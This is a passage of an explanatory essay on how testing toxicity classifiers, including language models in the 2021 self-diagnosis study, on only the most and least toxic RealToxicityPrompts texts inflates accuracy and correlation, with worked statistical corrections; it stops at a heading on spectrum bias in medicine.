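# Testing toxicity classifiers on only the most and least toxic examples: how it inflates results, and how to draw a test set instead

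## Toxicity scores, labels and test sets

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether people would find a text abusive, insulting or otherwise offensive. News sites and social platforms use these classifiers to sort comments for their moderators. Companies that build language models use them to clean training text and to grade what the finished models write. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on a test set, a collection of texts with labels they treat as correct, and counting how often its output matches the labels. The result depends on the classifier, on which texts are in the test set and on where the labels came from.

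Some test sets contain only the texts that an existing tool rates most toxic and those it rates least toxic. Schick, Udupa and Schütze drew a test set this way in 2021 to study whether language models can recognise toxic text. They took the texts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, with toxicity ratings from Google's Perspective API.

### The Perspective score

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run Perspective API since 2017. Given a short text, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for the attribute TOXICITY and separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service was free and fast, and many researchers used it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues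 (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

The score estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment as toxic. A user's post on GitHub quotes Jigsaw's example, in which "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would call it toxic. Rieder and Skop (2021) point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the score therefore doesn't measure severity. More readers should recognise a text at 0.95 as an insult than a text at 0.65, but the first is not necessarily a worse insult. So a researcher who picks the highest-scoring texts in a collection is picking the ones the tool classifies as toxic with the most confidence.

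The scores are based on human judgements. Rieder and Skop report that, for the early English model, crowd workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label.

Jigsaw also adjusts its model's raw output to serve as a calibrated probability, which means that among all comments that score s, a share s should be toxic, or P(toxic | score = s) = s. The adjustment uses isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from raw outputs to the observed share of toxic labels. It can stretch or compress the scale, but it cannot move a lower-scoring text above a higher-scoring one. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) relied on this adjustment in *RealToxicityPrompts* when they interpreted the score as a probability of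 toxicity.

A toxicity score can't always be read as the probability that a comment is toxic. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, as Hartmann and colleagues report it, the scores are calibrated on a set of comments that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Where toxic comments are rarer, the same score corresponds to a lower probability. If toxic and non-toxic comments in a new population each have the same distribution of scores as in the balanced set, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds for a score s as s/(1 − s) times the odds that a random comment in the population is toxic. For a score of 0.7, in a population where one comment in ten is toxic, that is 0.7/0.3 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.26, or a probability of about 0.21.

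Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a gap of about this size. They collected tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 UK general election, drew 50 from each of twenty equal score bands, and had five trained annotators label all 1,000. Judged by majority vote, tweets with a Perspective score of about 0.7 had about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. The balance of Jigsaw's calibration set may not fully explain the gap, since these annotators may also have applied a stricter standard than Jigsaw's crowd workers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which also compared scores with human ratings, reports that the share of toxic comments rose with the score, but that they did not outnumber benign ones in any tenth of the scale. Comments with higher scores are therefore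 more likely to be toxic, but a score of 0.7 on ordinary text should not be taken to mean that seven in ten readers would call it toxic.

Researchers who want to count toxic texts, or to test a yes-or-no classifier, need a label rather than a probability. Gehman and colleagues labelled a prompt toxic if its score was above 0.5 and non-toxic otherwise. A label made with such a cutoff is a machine label, and the score behind it is a reference score. Researchers may also use reference scores to rank or select texts. A human label is one assigned by human annotators. The two kinds of label are easy to confuse when both appear in a data file as "toxic", but a classifier that matches machine labels agrees with Perspective, not necessarily with people.

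The cut also discards information, because texts scored 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label while a text scored 0.49 gets the opposite one. Cutting at 0.5 is a convention, and other researchers have cut at 0.7 or 0.8. The choice can matter a good deal. In the data of Vidgen and colleagues, the candidate Ivan Lewis received ten toxic tweets with the cut at 0.7 and two with it at 0.8.

### How RealToxicityPrompts was made

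To study how readily language models produce toxic text, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a large body of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score ranges (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1) rather than sampling at random from the whole corpus.

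They then split every sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the continuation, and scored each half separately with Perspective. At a threshold of 0.5, this gave 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts. Half of the full sentences had scored 0.5 or more by design, but little more than a fifth of the prompts did, because the offending words are usually in only one half of a sentence. The scores of prompts and continuations are even slightly negatively correlated, at −0.08. The prompts therefore lack the full sentences' even spread across the scale, and their average score is 0.29.

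The prompts average about twelve tokens (words or pieces of words), and each is the beginning of a text for a language model to continue. Gehman and colleagues gave them to five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and Perspective scored those as well. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones.

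The researchers published these model-written texts with their scores. "The RealToxicityPrompts data" can therefore mean either half-sentences that people wrote on the web or text that language models wrote in reply to them, and testing a classifier on one kind of text does not test it on the other.

The wide spread of scores lets researchers see how a model's output changes with the toxicity of its prompt. Some labels near 0.5 are doubtful, but that matters little for this purpose. The data was not designed for testing classifiers. A test set made from it would contain a mix of texts that no website would receive, and the labels it treats as correct were themselves produced by a classifier.

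### Scores that change, and a service that closes

The scores used as right answers have also changed over time. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of full sentences scoring from 0.75 to 1 fell from 25,000 at the dataset's release to 5,228, while the number in the bottom range grew to 48,600.

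After Perspective changed, some 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 moved the other way. Some texts therefore now rank above others they used to rank below, which would not have happened if Perspective had become more lenient by a uniform rule. The date of scoring can affect which texts count as the most toxic in the collection, as well as how many count as toxic.

Jigsaw had developed a new model between the two scorings. In 2020 Perspective ran on a convolutional network trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) presented its successor, a single multilingual network that reads text byte by byte and was trained on 38 million human-labelled records. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift this replacement explains, because Jigsaw offered researchers no fixed versions to query and did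 not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the existing outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, and the ranking of the models by their share of toxic outputs changed.

Soon nobody will be able to repeat such a check, because Jigsaw announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. This preserves one late version of the scores for later comparison, but not the versions that earlier researchers used.

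### Measures of success

Suppose ten texts already have reference scores, and a new classifier scores each of them. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Text | Reference score | Machine label | New classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | toxic | 0.95 |
| B | 0.8 | toxic | 0.90 |
| C | 0.2 | non-toxic | 0.80 |
| D | 0.7 | toxic | 0.70 |
| E | 0.1 | non-toxic | 0.60 |
| F | 0.6 | toxic | 0.40 |
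| G | 0.3 | non-toxic | 0.30 |
| H | 0.1 | non-toxic | 0.20 |
| I | 0.1 | non-toxic | 0.10 |
| J | 0.2 | non-toxic | 0.05 |

Applying the same 0.5 cutoff to the new classifier's scores turns them into yes-or-no answers. A confusion table then counts the examples with each combination of answer and label.

| | Label: toxic | Label: non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: toxic | 3 | 2 |
| Classifier: non-toxic | 1 | 4 |

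Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, here (3 + 4)/10 = 0.70. Precision is the share of its "toxic" predictions that are correct, 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60. Recall is the share of the toxic texts that it identifies, 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Moderators waste time on harmless comments when precision is low, and miss abuse when recall is low.

These figures all change if the cut moves, but AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a cut. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one. The four toxic and six non-toxic texts make 24 pairs, and the classifier scores the toxic text higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24 = 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when calibration is poor. Vidgen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.90 for Perspective on the election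 tweets, where a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 0.2 probability of toxicity.

Average precision is also computed from the ranking. It is the mean of the precision values at each toxic text, counting down from the highest score. Here those values are 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B, 3/4 at D and 4/6 at F, so average precision is 0.85. This mean is one way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on prevalence, the share of texts in a population that are toxic.

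Pearson correlation compares the two columns of scores and does not use the labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The calculation starts with each score's difference from the mean of its column. The correlation is the sum of the products of each text's two differences, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For these ten texts that is 0.655/√(0.900 × 1.005) ≈ 0.69. Much of the shortfall from 1 comes from texts C and E, which the new classifier rates far above their reference scores.

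### Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

A conventional toxicity classifier learns from thousands of labelled comments. A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task from a prompt alone. Zero-shot prompting gives the model a description of the task and no labelled examples:

*Does the text "Nobody asked you" contain rude or disrespectful language? Answer yes or no.*

Few-shot prompting adds a small number of labelled examples and leaves the last label for the model to fill in:

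*"You are an idiot": toxic. "See you on Monday": non-toxic. "Nobody asked you":*

Schick, Udupa and Schütze used a zero-shot method they called self-diagnosis, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the answers Yes and No. Prabhumoye and colleagues later objected to the test texts that Schick and colleagues chose. They used few-shot prompts themselves and reported results on entire published test sets with human labels.

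Their objection concerns the texts that a test leaves out. An extreme sample is a test set made only of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts in a pool. The texts in between are the middle cases, which a classifier in use also has to classify, in whatever proportion people write them. What can we conclude from a classifier's result on an extreme sample about how it will do on other texts?

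## How the 2021 self-diagnosis test was built

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) wanted to know whether language models that sometimes write toxic text can also recognise it. If a model can tell from a plain description that a sentence is insulting, developers could use that ability to steer its writing without a list of banned words or further training. The second half of the paper proposes a way to do this, called self-debiasing, but the researchers first needed evidence that the ability exists.

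### The question and the score

In self-diagnosis, the model gets one question about each text. The prompt gives the text in quotation marks, continues with "Question: Does the above text contain rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language?" and breaks off after the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Schick and colleagues used two of these probabilities, those of Yes and No. If x is the text, y the description of the attribute and sdg(x, y) the prompt that combines them, the model's score is

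p(y | x) = p(Yes | sdg(x, y)) / [p(Yes | sdg(x, y)) + p(No | sdg(x, y))]

Dividing by the sum removes the probability that goes to other words. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.03 and No a probability of 0.02, and spreads the other 0.95 over words such as "The" and "I". The score is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

Some models tend to answer Yes whatever the question, so a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily point to toxicity. If a model's scores hover around 0.6 for harmless texts and around 0.8 for toxic ones, a threshold of 0.5 would label everything toxic, while 0.7 would separate the two groups quite well. The correlations need no threshold, but the accuracy figures do, so the authors chose one using 2,000 development examples set aside for this purpose. The accuracy figures therefore depend on labelled data, even though the prompts are zero-shot.

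The authors ran the test for six of Perspective's attributes, changing only the description in the question.

| Attribute | What the question asked about |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness |
| Severe toxicity | strong hatred, aggression and disrespect |
| Sexually explicit | explicit sexual content |
| Threat | threats |
| Profanity | swearing and other obscenities |
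| Identity attack | hostility towards a person for who they are |

They tested two families of models on these questions, each in several sizes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue a text, and the largest version, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google trained T5 to fill gaps in a text, and the largest version has 11 billion parameters.

### Ten thousand from each end

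The test used the sentences generated by GPT-2 in the RealToxicityPrompts release, not the half-sentences from the web. The term "self-diagnosis" is a little imprecise. T5 generated none of these texts, and GPT2-XL was probably classifying text from a smaller version of GPT-2, since Gehman and colleagues used the smallest one for their main experiments.

Perspective is also less reliable on text by GPT-2 than on web documents. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts authors judged 100 texts of each kind. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and on 80% of the GPT-2 texts, with a correlation of 0.65.

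For each attribute, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 texts that Perspective rated most likely to show it and the 10,000 it rated least likely. This gave six test sets of 20,000 texts each. They labeled a text as showing the attribute if its Perspective score was above 0.5. They measured the model's accuracy against these labels and the Pearson correlation between its scores and Perspective's.

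### Results

The smallest model did no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT2-XL reached an average accuracy of 72.7% and an average correlation of 0.51, and the largest T5 reached 87.3% and 0.74. Performance rose with size in both families. The authors concluded that pretrained models recognise their own undesirable output "to a considerable degree".

That is fair for T5 but rather generous for GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL had an average error rate of 27.3%, or about 5,500 wrong answers per set of 20,000 texts, even though every text came from the top or bottom of the ranking.

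The authors also compared GPT2-XL with people. Its correlation with Perspective on the toxicity attribute was 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues had found between their own judgements and Perspective's on GPT-2 text. The comparison may favour the model, because its figure comes from a sample of only the most and least toxic texts, and leaving out middle cases tends to raise a correlation. Gehman and colleagues don't explain in their footnote how they picked their 100 texts, so nobody can tell whether the model agreed with Perspective about as well as people do or had an easier set of texts.

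Zero-shot results often depend on the wording of the prompt, so Schick and colleagues varied theirs. Accuracy changed little with most single-word substitutions, or when "true" and "false" replaced Yes and No. Removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it sharply for nearly every model, although larger models still did better than smaller ones. The trend with size is therefore more reliable than any single accuracy figure, such as 72.7%, which depends on the prompt as well as the texts.

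Three Princeton students later repeated the GPT2-XL test and got lower figures. In *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) again took the top and bottom 10,000 examples per attribute and chose the threshold on a validation set. They report an average accuracy of 65.8% and an average correlation of 0.35, including two attributes they added, insult and political bias. Over the six original attributes, the averages are about 65% and 0.33. Identity attack had the worst results, with an accuracy of 61% and a correlation of 0.15.

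Kumar and colleagues blame the drop on an update that added GPT-3 text to the dataset. It seems at least as likely that they tested GPT2-XL on human writing, whereas the original test used text generated by GPT-2. They describe their source as about 100,000 "language model generations", but 100,000 is the number of half-sentences from the web, and elsewhere in the paper they call the same items naturally occurring prompts. They also obtained their Perspective scores two years later, after its model had changed. Whatever the reason for the drop, the difficulty of a test built from 10,000 texts at each end depends on the pool they come from and the scores used to rank them.

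### Details missing from the published method

Schick and colleagues describe their pool only as "tens of thousands" of sentences. Since they always took 20,000, the pool's size determines how extreme the sample was.

| Texts in the pool | Share taken from each end | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 60,000 | 17% | 67% |
| 99,000 | 10% | 80% |
| 2.5 million | 0.4% | 99% |

If the pool held 30,000 of GPT-2's texts, the test's 20,000 covered two thirds of them, including many ranked near the middle. If it held 99,000, the test covered a fifth. The RealToxicityPrompts paper doesn't show which figure is closer. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write 10,000 texts without a prompt, which is too few to supply the test's 20,000. They also had it write 25 continuations for each of some 99,000 prompts, which makes about 2.5 million texts, far more than tens of thousands. The pool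 may have been a selection from these continuations, perhaps one for each prompt.

The code for *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) is public, but its instructions, as reproduced in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, don't give the size of the pool the test texts came from or a rule for selecting them. The user has to supply a file of texts with the attribute scores already attached. The only sample line is half a sentence about Bernie Sanders and a list of amendments, with a toxicity score of 0.11 and a threat score of 0.18.

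The published description of the method also omits how the authors chose the 2,000 development examples. If these also came from the two extremes, the threshold suits a test without middle cases. When two groups of scores lie far apart, many thresholds separate them about equally well, and the one that does best on the development examples may work poorly on ordinary text. If the authors instead drew the development examples at random from the pool, the threshold suits ordinary text better and might have slightly lowered accuracy on the extreme sample.

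For rare attributes such as threats, even the 10,000 highest-scoring texts may include many that are unlikely to contain the attribute. In the self-debiasing experiments, Schick and colleagues had GPT2-XL continue the dataset's most troublesome prompts, and only 16% of its outputs counted as threats. At that rate a pool would need 62,500 texts to contain 10,000 threats, and ordinary prompts should produce threats less often. In a smaller pool, the top 10,000 would include texts scoring below 0.5, which the authors labelled as non-threats. The "extreme" sample would then contain some middle cases, and the two classes would be unequal. If only 3,000 of the 20,000 texts scored above 0.5, a program that always answered No would be 85% accurate.

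The replication gives some indirect evidence that the split was not so lopsided. A tuned threshold can give every text the same label, so accuracy should not fall far below the share of the larger class if the validation set resembles the test set. GPT2-XL scored 62% on threats for Kumar and colleagues, which suggests that neither class made up much more than 62% of their set. They also note that most of the texts they kept had scores close to 0 or 1. But they probably used a different pool of texts, and the class sizes in the 2021 test remain unknown.

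### The objection, and the case for the design

Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues raised this objection later in 2021, in *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*. They describe self-diagnosis as the work closest to their own, but they studied text written by people, which they expected to be harder because of its sarcasm and humour, and they used human labels instead of Perspective's. They say the most important difference is the choice of test texts. The self-diagnosis researchers "sample the extreme cases of toxicity" and report zero-shot performance, while Prabhumoye and colleagues report few-shot performance on the entire test sets of two datasets.

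The description is accurate as far as anyone can check without knowing the pool, but it takes up only a few sentences in a related-work section. Prabhumoye and colleagues did not run self-diagnosis on the texts that the 2021 test left out, or run their own method on only the most and least toxic texts, so they do not estimate how much the selection raised the figures. Their comparison also changes the prompts, the models, who wrote the texts and where the labels came from, so a gap between the two papers' results could come from any of these.

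Schick and colleagues had good reasons for a design like theirs, though they don't argue for it at length. The data already included Perspective's scores. Labelling 20,000 texts for each of six attributes by hand would have taken 120,000 judgements, even with one annotator per text. A random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer attributes, so a model that never recognised a threat could still have scored well. Taking the 10,000 top-ranked texts for each attribute gives the positive class as many examples of that attribute as the pool allows.

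The design also suits a first test of whether an ability exists at all. A model that can't tell the most threatening sentences in a pool from the least threatening is unlikely to manage subtler ones, so the smallest model's failure is informative. Every model answered questions about the same texts, so the selection alone can't easily explain the improvement with size. The test doesn't show how steep that improvement would be on middle cases, because large models may pull ahead on obvious insults sooner than on doubtful ones.

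Self-debiasing, the intended use, can also work with rough recognition. At each word, the method compares the model's ordinary probabilities with those it gives after a prompt that encourages toxic text, and it lowers the probability of words that the prompt makes more likely. Kumar and colleagues report that this cut unwanted attributes by 47% on average in the original experiments. Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025) have since taken up the approach for stereotypes in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*. Comment moderation is harder because it includes decisions about comments that are neither plainly abusive nor plainly harmless. The 2021 authors neither tested moderation nor made claims about it, so their 87.3% figure does not measure the accuracy of a moderation tool.

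### Other studies that drop the middle

Other researchers have removed middle cases by setting two cut-offs and discarding the texts between them. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, looked for unusual patterns in the internal activity of language models as they process false or toxic sentences. For toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts and treated texts scoring below 0.3 as harmless and those above 0.7 as toxic, a rule they took from a 2021 paper by Wang, Sudhakar and Ji. Of 99,442 texts, 44,958 counted as harmless and 3,642 as toxic, so the rule excluded about half.

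The toxic group is so small because each text is a prompt joined to its continuation, and its score is the average of their two Perspective scores, which are seldom both high. A sentence whose halves score 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.5, so an obvious insult with a polite ending is dropped as if it were a borderline case. The "middle" that a study drops can therefore include texts that any reader would find easy to classify.

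An easier selection of texts did not guarantee a good result. Rateike and colleagues left out texts of middling toxicity and assembled test sets of 800 texts in which as few as one in ten was toxic. When they applied their method to BERT, an older language model from Google, only 8% to 15% of the texts it flagged in these sets were toxic. Flagging texts at random would give 10%.

A more recent paper, *Safe at the Margins* (2025), selected test examples by human ratings. It trained a language model to respond safely in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and tested it partly on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Annotators had rated how hateful each statement would seem if a person had written it, and how hateful if an AI had. The paper kept a statement only if both ratings were 2 or less, or both were 4 or more, "to ensure a higher quality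 evaluation set". The test graded the model's responses to these statements rather than its ability to classify them, but it left a similar gap in the evidence, because the results don't cover how the model responds to a statement that annotators rated 3. Clear ratings that agree make the labels more dependable, which can reasonably be called quality, but they don't make the set more like the messages that users send.

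Dropping the middle examples is far from universal. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments from news sites, and splits them at a toxicity score of 0.5 without removing those near the cutoff. Only 8% of the comments count as toxic. The tests in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) resemble self-diagnosis more closely. In one, current language models are given a comment and Perspective's definition of toxicity, and rate the comment from 0 to 100. Other prompts offer "hard to say" as an answer for middle cases. The paper uses a development set to find the cutoff that best matches the human labels, and for every prompt tested, that cutoff counts "hard to say" as not toxic.

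## Why leaving out the middle raises accuracy and correlation

A classifier makes most of its mistakes on texts near the line between toxic and non-toxic, where a small error in its score can change the answer. Leaving those texts out of a test raises accuracy without improving the classifier. It also raises the correlation between the classifier's scores and the reference scores, for a slightly different reason. A simple statistical model shows how large both effects can be.

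### Accuracy in a simple model

Let T be a text's reference score, on a scale where the scores in the pool follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A text counts as toxic if T is above 0, so half the pool is toxic. The classifier gives the text the score

M = rT + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is random noise, also standard normal and unrelated to T. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and sets how closely the classifier's scores follow the reference scores. Over the whole pool M is standard normal as well, and its correlation with T is exactly r. The classifier answers "toxic" whenever M is above 0.

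Suppose r = 0.5. For a text at T = 0.1, just over the line, the classifier is right only 52% of the time because the noise is much larger than the signal. It is right 72% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. In general, the probability that it is right is Φ(r|T|/√(1 − r²)), where |T| is the text's distance from the line and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

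Averaged over the whole pool, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or 67% for r = 0.5. AUC has a similar formula, 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2), which gives 0.73 for the same r. For an extreme sample, the average covers only texts beyond a cutoff at each end. That average has no such simple formula, so I calculated the figures below by numerical integration. Every row is for the same classifier, with r = 0.5.

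| Texts in the test | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 67% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Top and bottom 33% | 73% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Top and bottom 20% | 78% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Top and bottom 10% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Top and bottom 0.4% | 95% | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The last row is the share that the self-diagnosis test would have taken if its pool had held all 2.5 million of GPT-2's continuations. Even the less drastic selection in the 10% row makes a mediocre classifier look quite good. It gets 84% of the test texts right but only 62% of the other four fifths of the pool.

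In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, the largest T5 model's accuracy averaged 87.3% over the six attributes. If its test texts were the top and bottom 10% of a pool like the one modeled here, T5's correlation (r) on the whole pool would be about 0.56 and its accuracy about 69%. If they were the top and bottom 20%, its accuracy on the whole pool would be about 73%.

We can make a rougher estimate without the bell curve. Accuracy on the whole pool is the average of accuracy on the extremes and accuracy on the middle, weighted by the number of texts in each. Suppose T5's accuracy on the middle was between 50%, the same as a coin toss, and the 87% it scored on the extremes. Its accuracy on the whole pool would then be between 57% and 87% if the test covered a fifth of the pool, and between 75% and 87% if it covered two thirds. We can't tell which range applies without knowing the size of the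 pool.

### Correlation

Correlation rises because the selection spreads out the reference scores and leaves the noise alone. In the whole pool, the variance of M has two parts: r² comes from T and 1 − r² comes from the noise. Taking texts from the two ends multiplies the variance of T by some factor u², so the first part grows to r²u² while the second stays at 1 − r². The squared correlation is the share of M's variance that comes from T. In the extreme sample it is therefore

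r'² = r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²)

and taking the square root gives

r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The factor u² depends on how the reference scores are distributed. For a normal distribution with a share p of the pool taken from each end, u² is 1 + t × φ(t)/p, where t is the cutoff and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. With 10% from each end, t is 1.282 and φ(t) is 0.1755, so u² is 1 + 1.282 × 0.1755/0.10, or about 3.25. A correlation of 0.50 then becomes 0.72.

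The effect is largest for middling correlations. With the same selection, 0.10 becomes 0.18 and 0.90 becomes 0.97.

The same algebra runs backwards. Selection multiplies the ratio r²/(1 − r²), a measure of signal against noise, by u². Dividing by u² therefore undoes it, which gives

r = r' / √(u² − r'²(u² − 1))

Leaving out the middle doesn't change the slope. When T goes up by one unit, M goes up by r on average, in both the extreme sample and the whole pool. A researcher who reports this slope in the original units of the scores avoids the inflation, as long as the relationship is a straight line.

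### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists have drawn samples this way for more than a century and call it the extreme-groups approach. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, describe an early case from 1900, when Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, gave a battery of mental tests to the five children in a class of 32 who seemed most intelligent and the six who seemed least. Later researchers have selected the most and least introverted people in a sample, or the angriest and calmest drivers.

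The approach has the advantage of greater statistical power, the chance that a study detects a relationship that exists. Preacher and colleagues' formula for power contains the same quantity, 1 + t × φ(t)/p. It implies that 100 people from the top and bottom 10% give about as much power as 325 people drawn at random, if the only question is whether a straight-line relationship exists. This saves considerable time when each person takes an hour to test.

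The same selection also distorts the estimate of how strong the relationship is. Preacher and colleagues recommend the approach, if at all, only for detecting an effect and its direction. They advise against treating the resulting correlations as estimates for the population, comparing them statistically or pooling them in a meta-analysis. They also quote a harsher description of the approach, "a favorite dodge of lazy researchers", from the statistician Robert Wherry in 1984.

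The self-diagnosis test's results are good evidence that the ability exists and grows with model size. But the correlations of 0.51 for GPT2-XL and 0.74 for T5 depend on the spread of reference scores in the sample, as does the lower figure in the replication by Kumar, Ma and Zeligson. The same classifier would get different correlations on two pools with different spreads.

Statistical power is a weak reason for extreme sampling here, except when the attribute is rare, as threats are. With 20,000 texts drawn at random, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.007, so even a very weak relationship would be detectable. Extreme sampling also saved some computing, since the models had to process only the selected texts. If researchers already have both scores for every text, discarding the middle reduces power, as Preacher and colleagues point out.

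### Where Perspective scores depart from the model

The correlation formula assumes that M rises linearly with T and that the noise is equally large everywhere. The accuracy figures also assume a bell curve centred on the toxicity threshold. Perspective scores fit none of these assumptions well.

Most web text scores near zero for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues scored the roughly 8 million documents in the OpenWebText Corpus and found that only 2.1% reached 0.5. For an experiment on making GPT-2 less toxic, they took about 2% of the documents from each end of the ranking. The least toxic group scored between 0 and 0.03. The most toxic group scored between 0.50 and 0.99 but averaged 0.59, so many of its documents were just above the usual cutoff for toxic. GPT-2's continuations are a different kind of text, and many followed toxic prompts, so their scores may be less skewed. But in a skewed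 pool, taking the same number of texts from each end can combine texts that have extremely low scores with texts that are only moderately toxic.

The shape of the score distribution also changes u². Suppose a skewed pool has one text in 50 scoring 0.9 and the rest scoring 0.1. Selecting the top and bottom 2% makes the two scores equally common and multiplies the variance by almost 13, compared with about 6 for a normal distribution. If the scores are spread evenly, taking 10% from each end multiplies the variance by 2.4, compared with 3.25 for a normal distribution. Anyone with the scores of the whole pool can calculate u² directly, without assuming a shape.

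Even then, the relationship may not be a straight line, and the noise may not be constant. Perspective's scores and the self-diagnosis scores both stop at 0 and 1, so scores near either limit have little room to vary. A classifier that reacts mainly to swearwords could also give almost the same score to everything from polite remarks to veiled insults, then a much higher score once an obscenity appears. Preacher and colleagues mention a similar pattern in psychology, where two measures are strongly related at the extremes but have no stable relationship in between. The backward formula would overestimate the correlation across the whole pool for a classifier like that, and underestimate it for one that was unusually good at doubtful cases.

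The extreme sample can't show which of these is true, because it leaves out the middle texts that would reveal a curve. Preacher and colleagues advise against the approach whenever a researcher can't rule out a curved relationship. They also note that nobody had formally studied how it behaves when scores are severely skewed and left continuous. So corrected figures for the self-diagnosis test are best read as illustrations.

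### Did GPT2-XL agree with Perspective as well as people do?

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* compares GPT2-XL's correlation of 0.64 with Perspective on toxicity to the correlation of 0.65 between human judgements and Perspective. The paper uses the comparison to remind readers that Perspective is itself imperfect, but they could easily take it to mean that GPT2-XL judged toxicity about as well as a person, so the 0.64 is still worth correcting.

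A correlation of 0.64 measured on only the top and bottom 10% of examples corresponds to 0.42 without that selection. For r = 0.64, the ratio r²/(1 − r²) is 0.694. Dividing it by 3.25 to undo the selection gives 0.214, which is the ratio for r = 0.42. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Share taken from each end | u² | Correlation implied for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.47 | 0.57 |
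| 20% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 3.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.4% | 8.86 | 0.27 |

These figures are illustrations. The size of the pool is unknown, and the calculation treats its scores as normally distributed.

The human figure is uncertain too, because Gehman and colleagues don't say how they chose their 100 texts. If they chose them at random, 0.65 applies to the whole range of GPT-2's output and should be compared with the figures in the right-hand column. If they chose texts from all parts of the scale to include enough toxic ones, the selection also raised the human figure, and the true gap is smaller.

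A sample of 100 is also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.65 in a random sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.75. GPT2-XL's implied correlations of 0.42 and 0.49 are below that interval, though 0.49 only just. The implied 0.57 is inside it, so if the test took a third of the pool from each end, the model might still have been level with the human judges.

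The human judges' 80% agreement with Perspective suggests that they gave yes-or-no answers, which may widen the gap further. Splitting a normally distributed judgement at its median lowers its correlation with any other variable by about a fifth, and an uneven split lowers it more. GPT2-XL's scores were continuous, so their correlation was not reduced in this way.

GPT2-XL's scores probably matched Perspective's less closely than people's ratings did, but the published numbers aren't enough to show by how much. A direct test would need one random sample of GPT-2's texts, scored by GPT2-XL and rated by people on the same scale.

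### Spectrum bias in medicine

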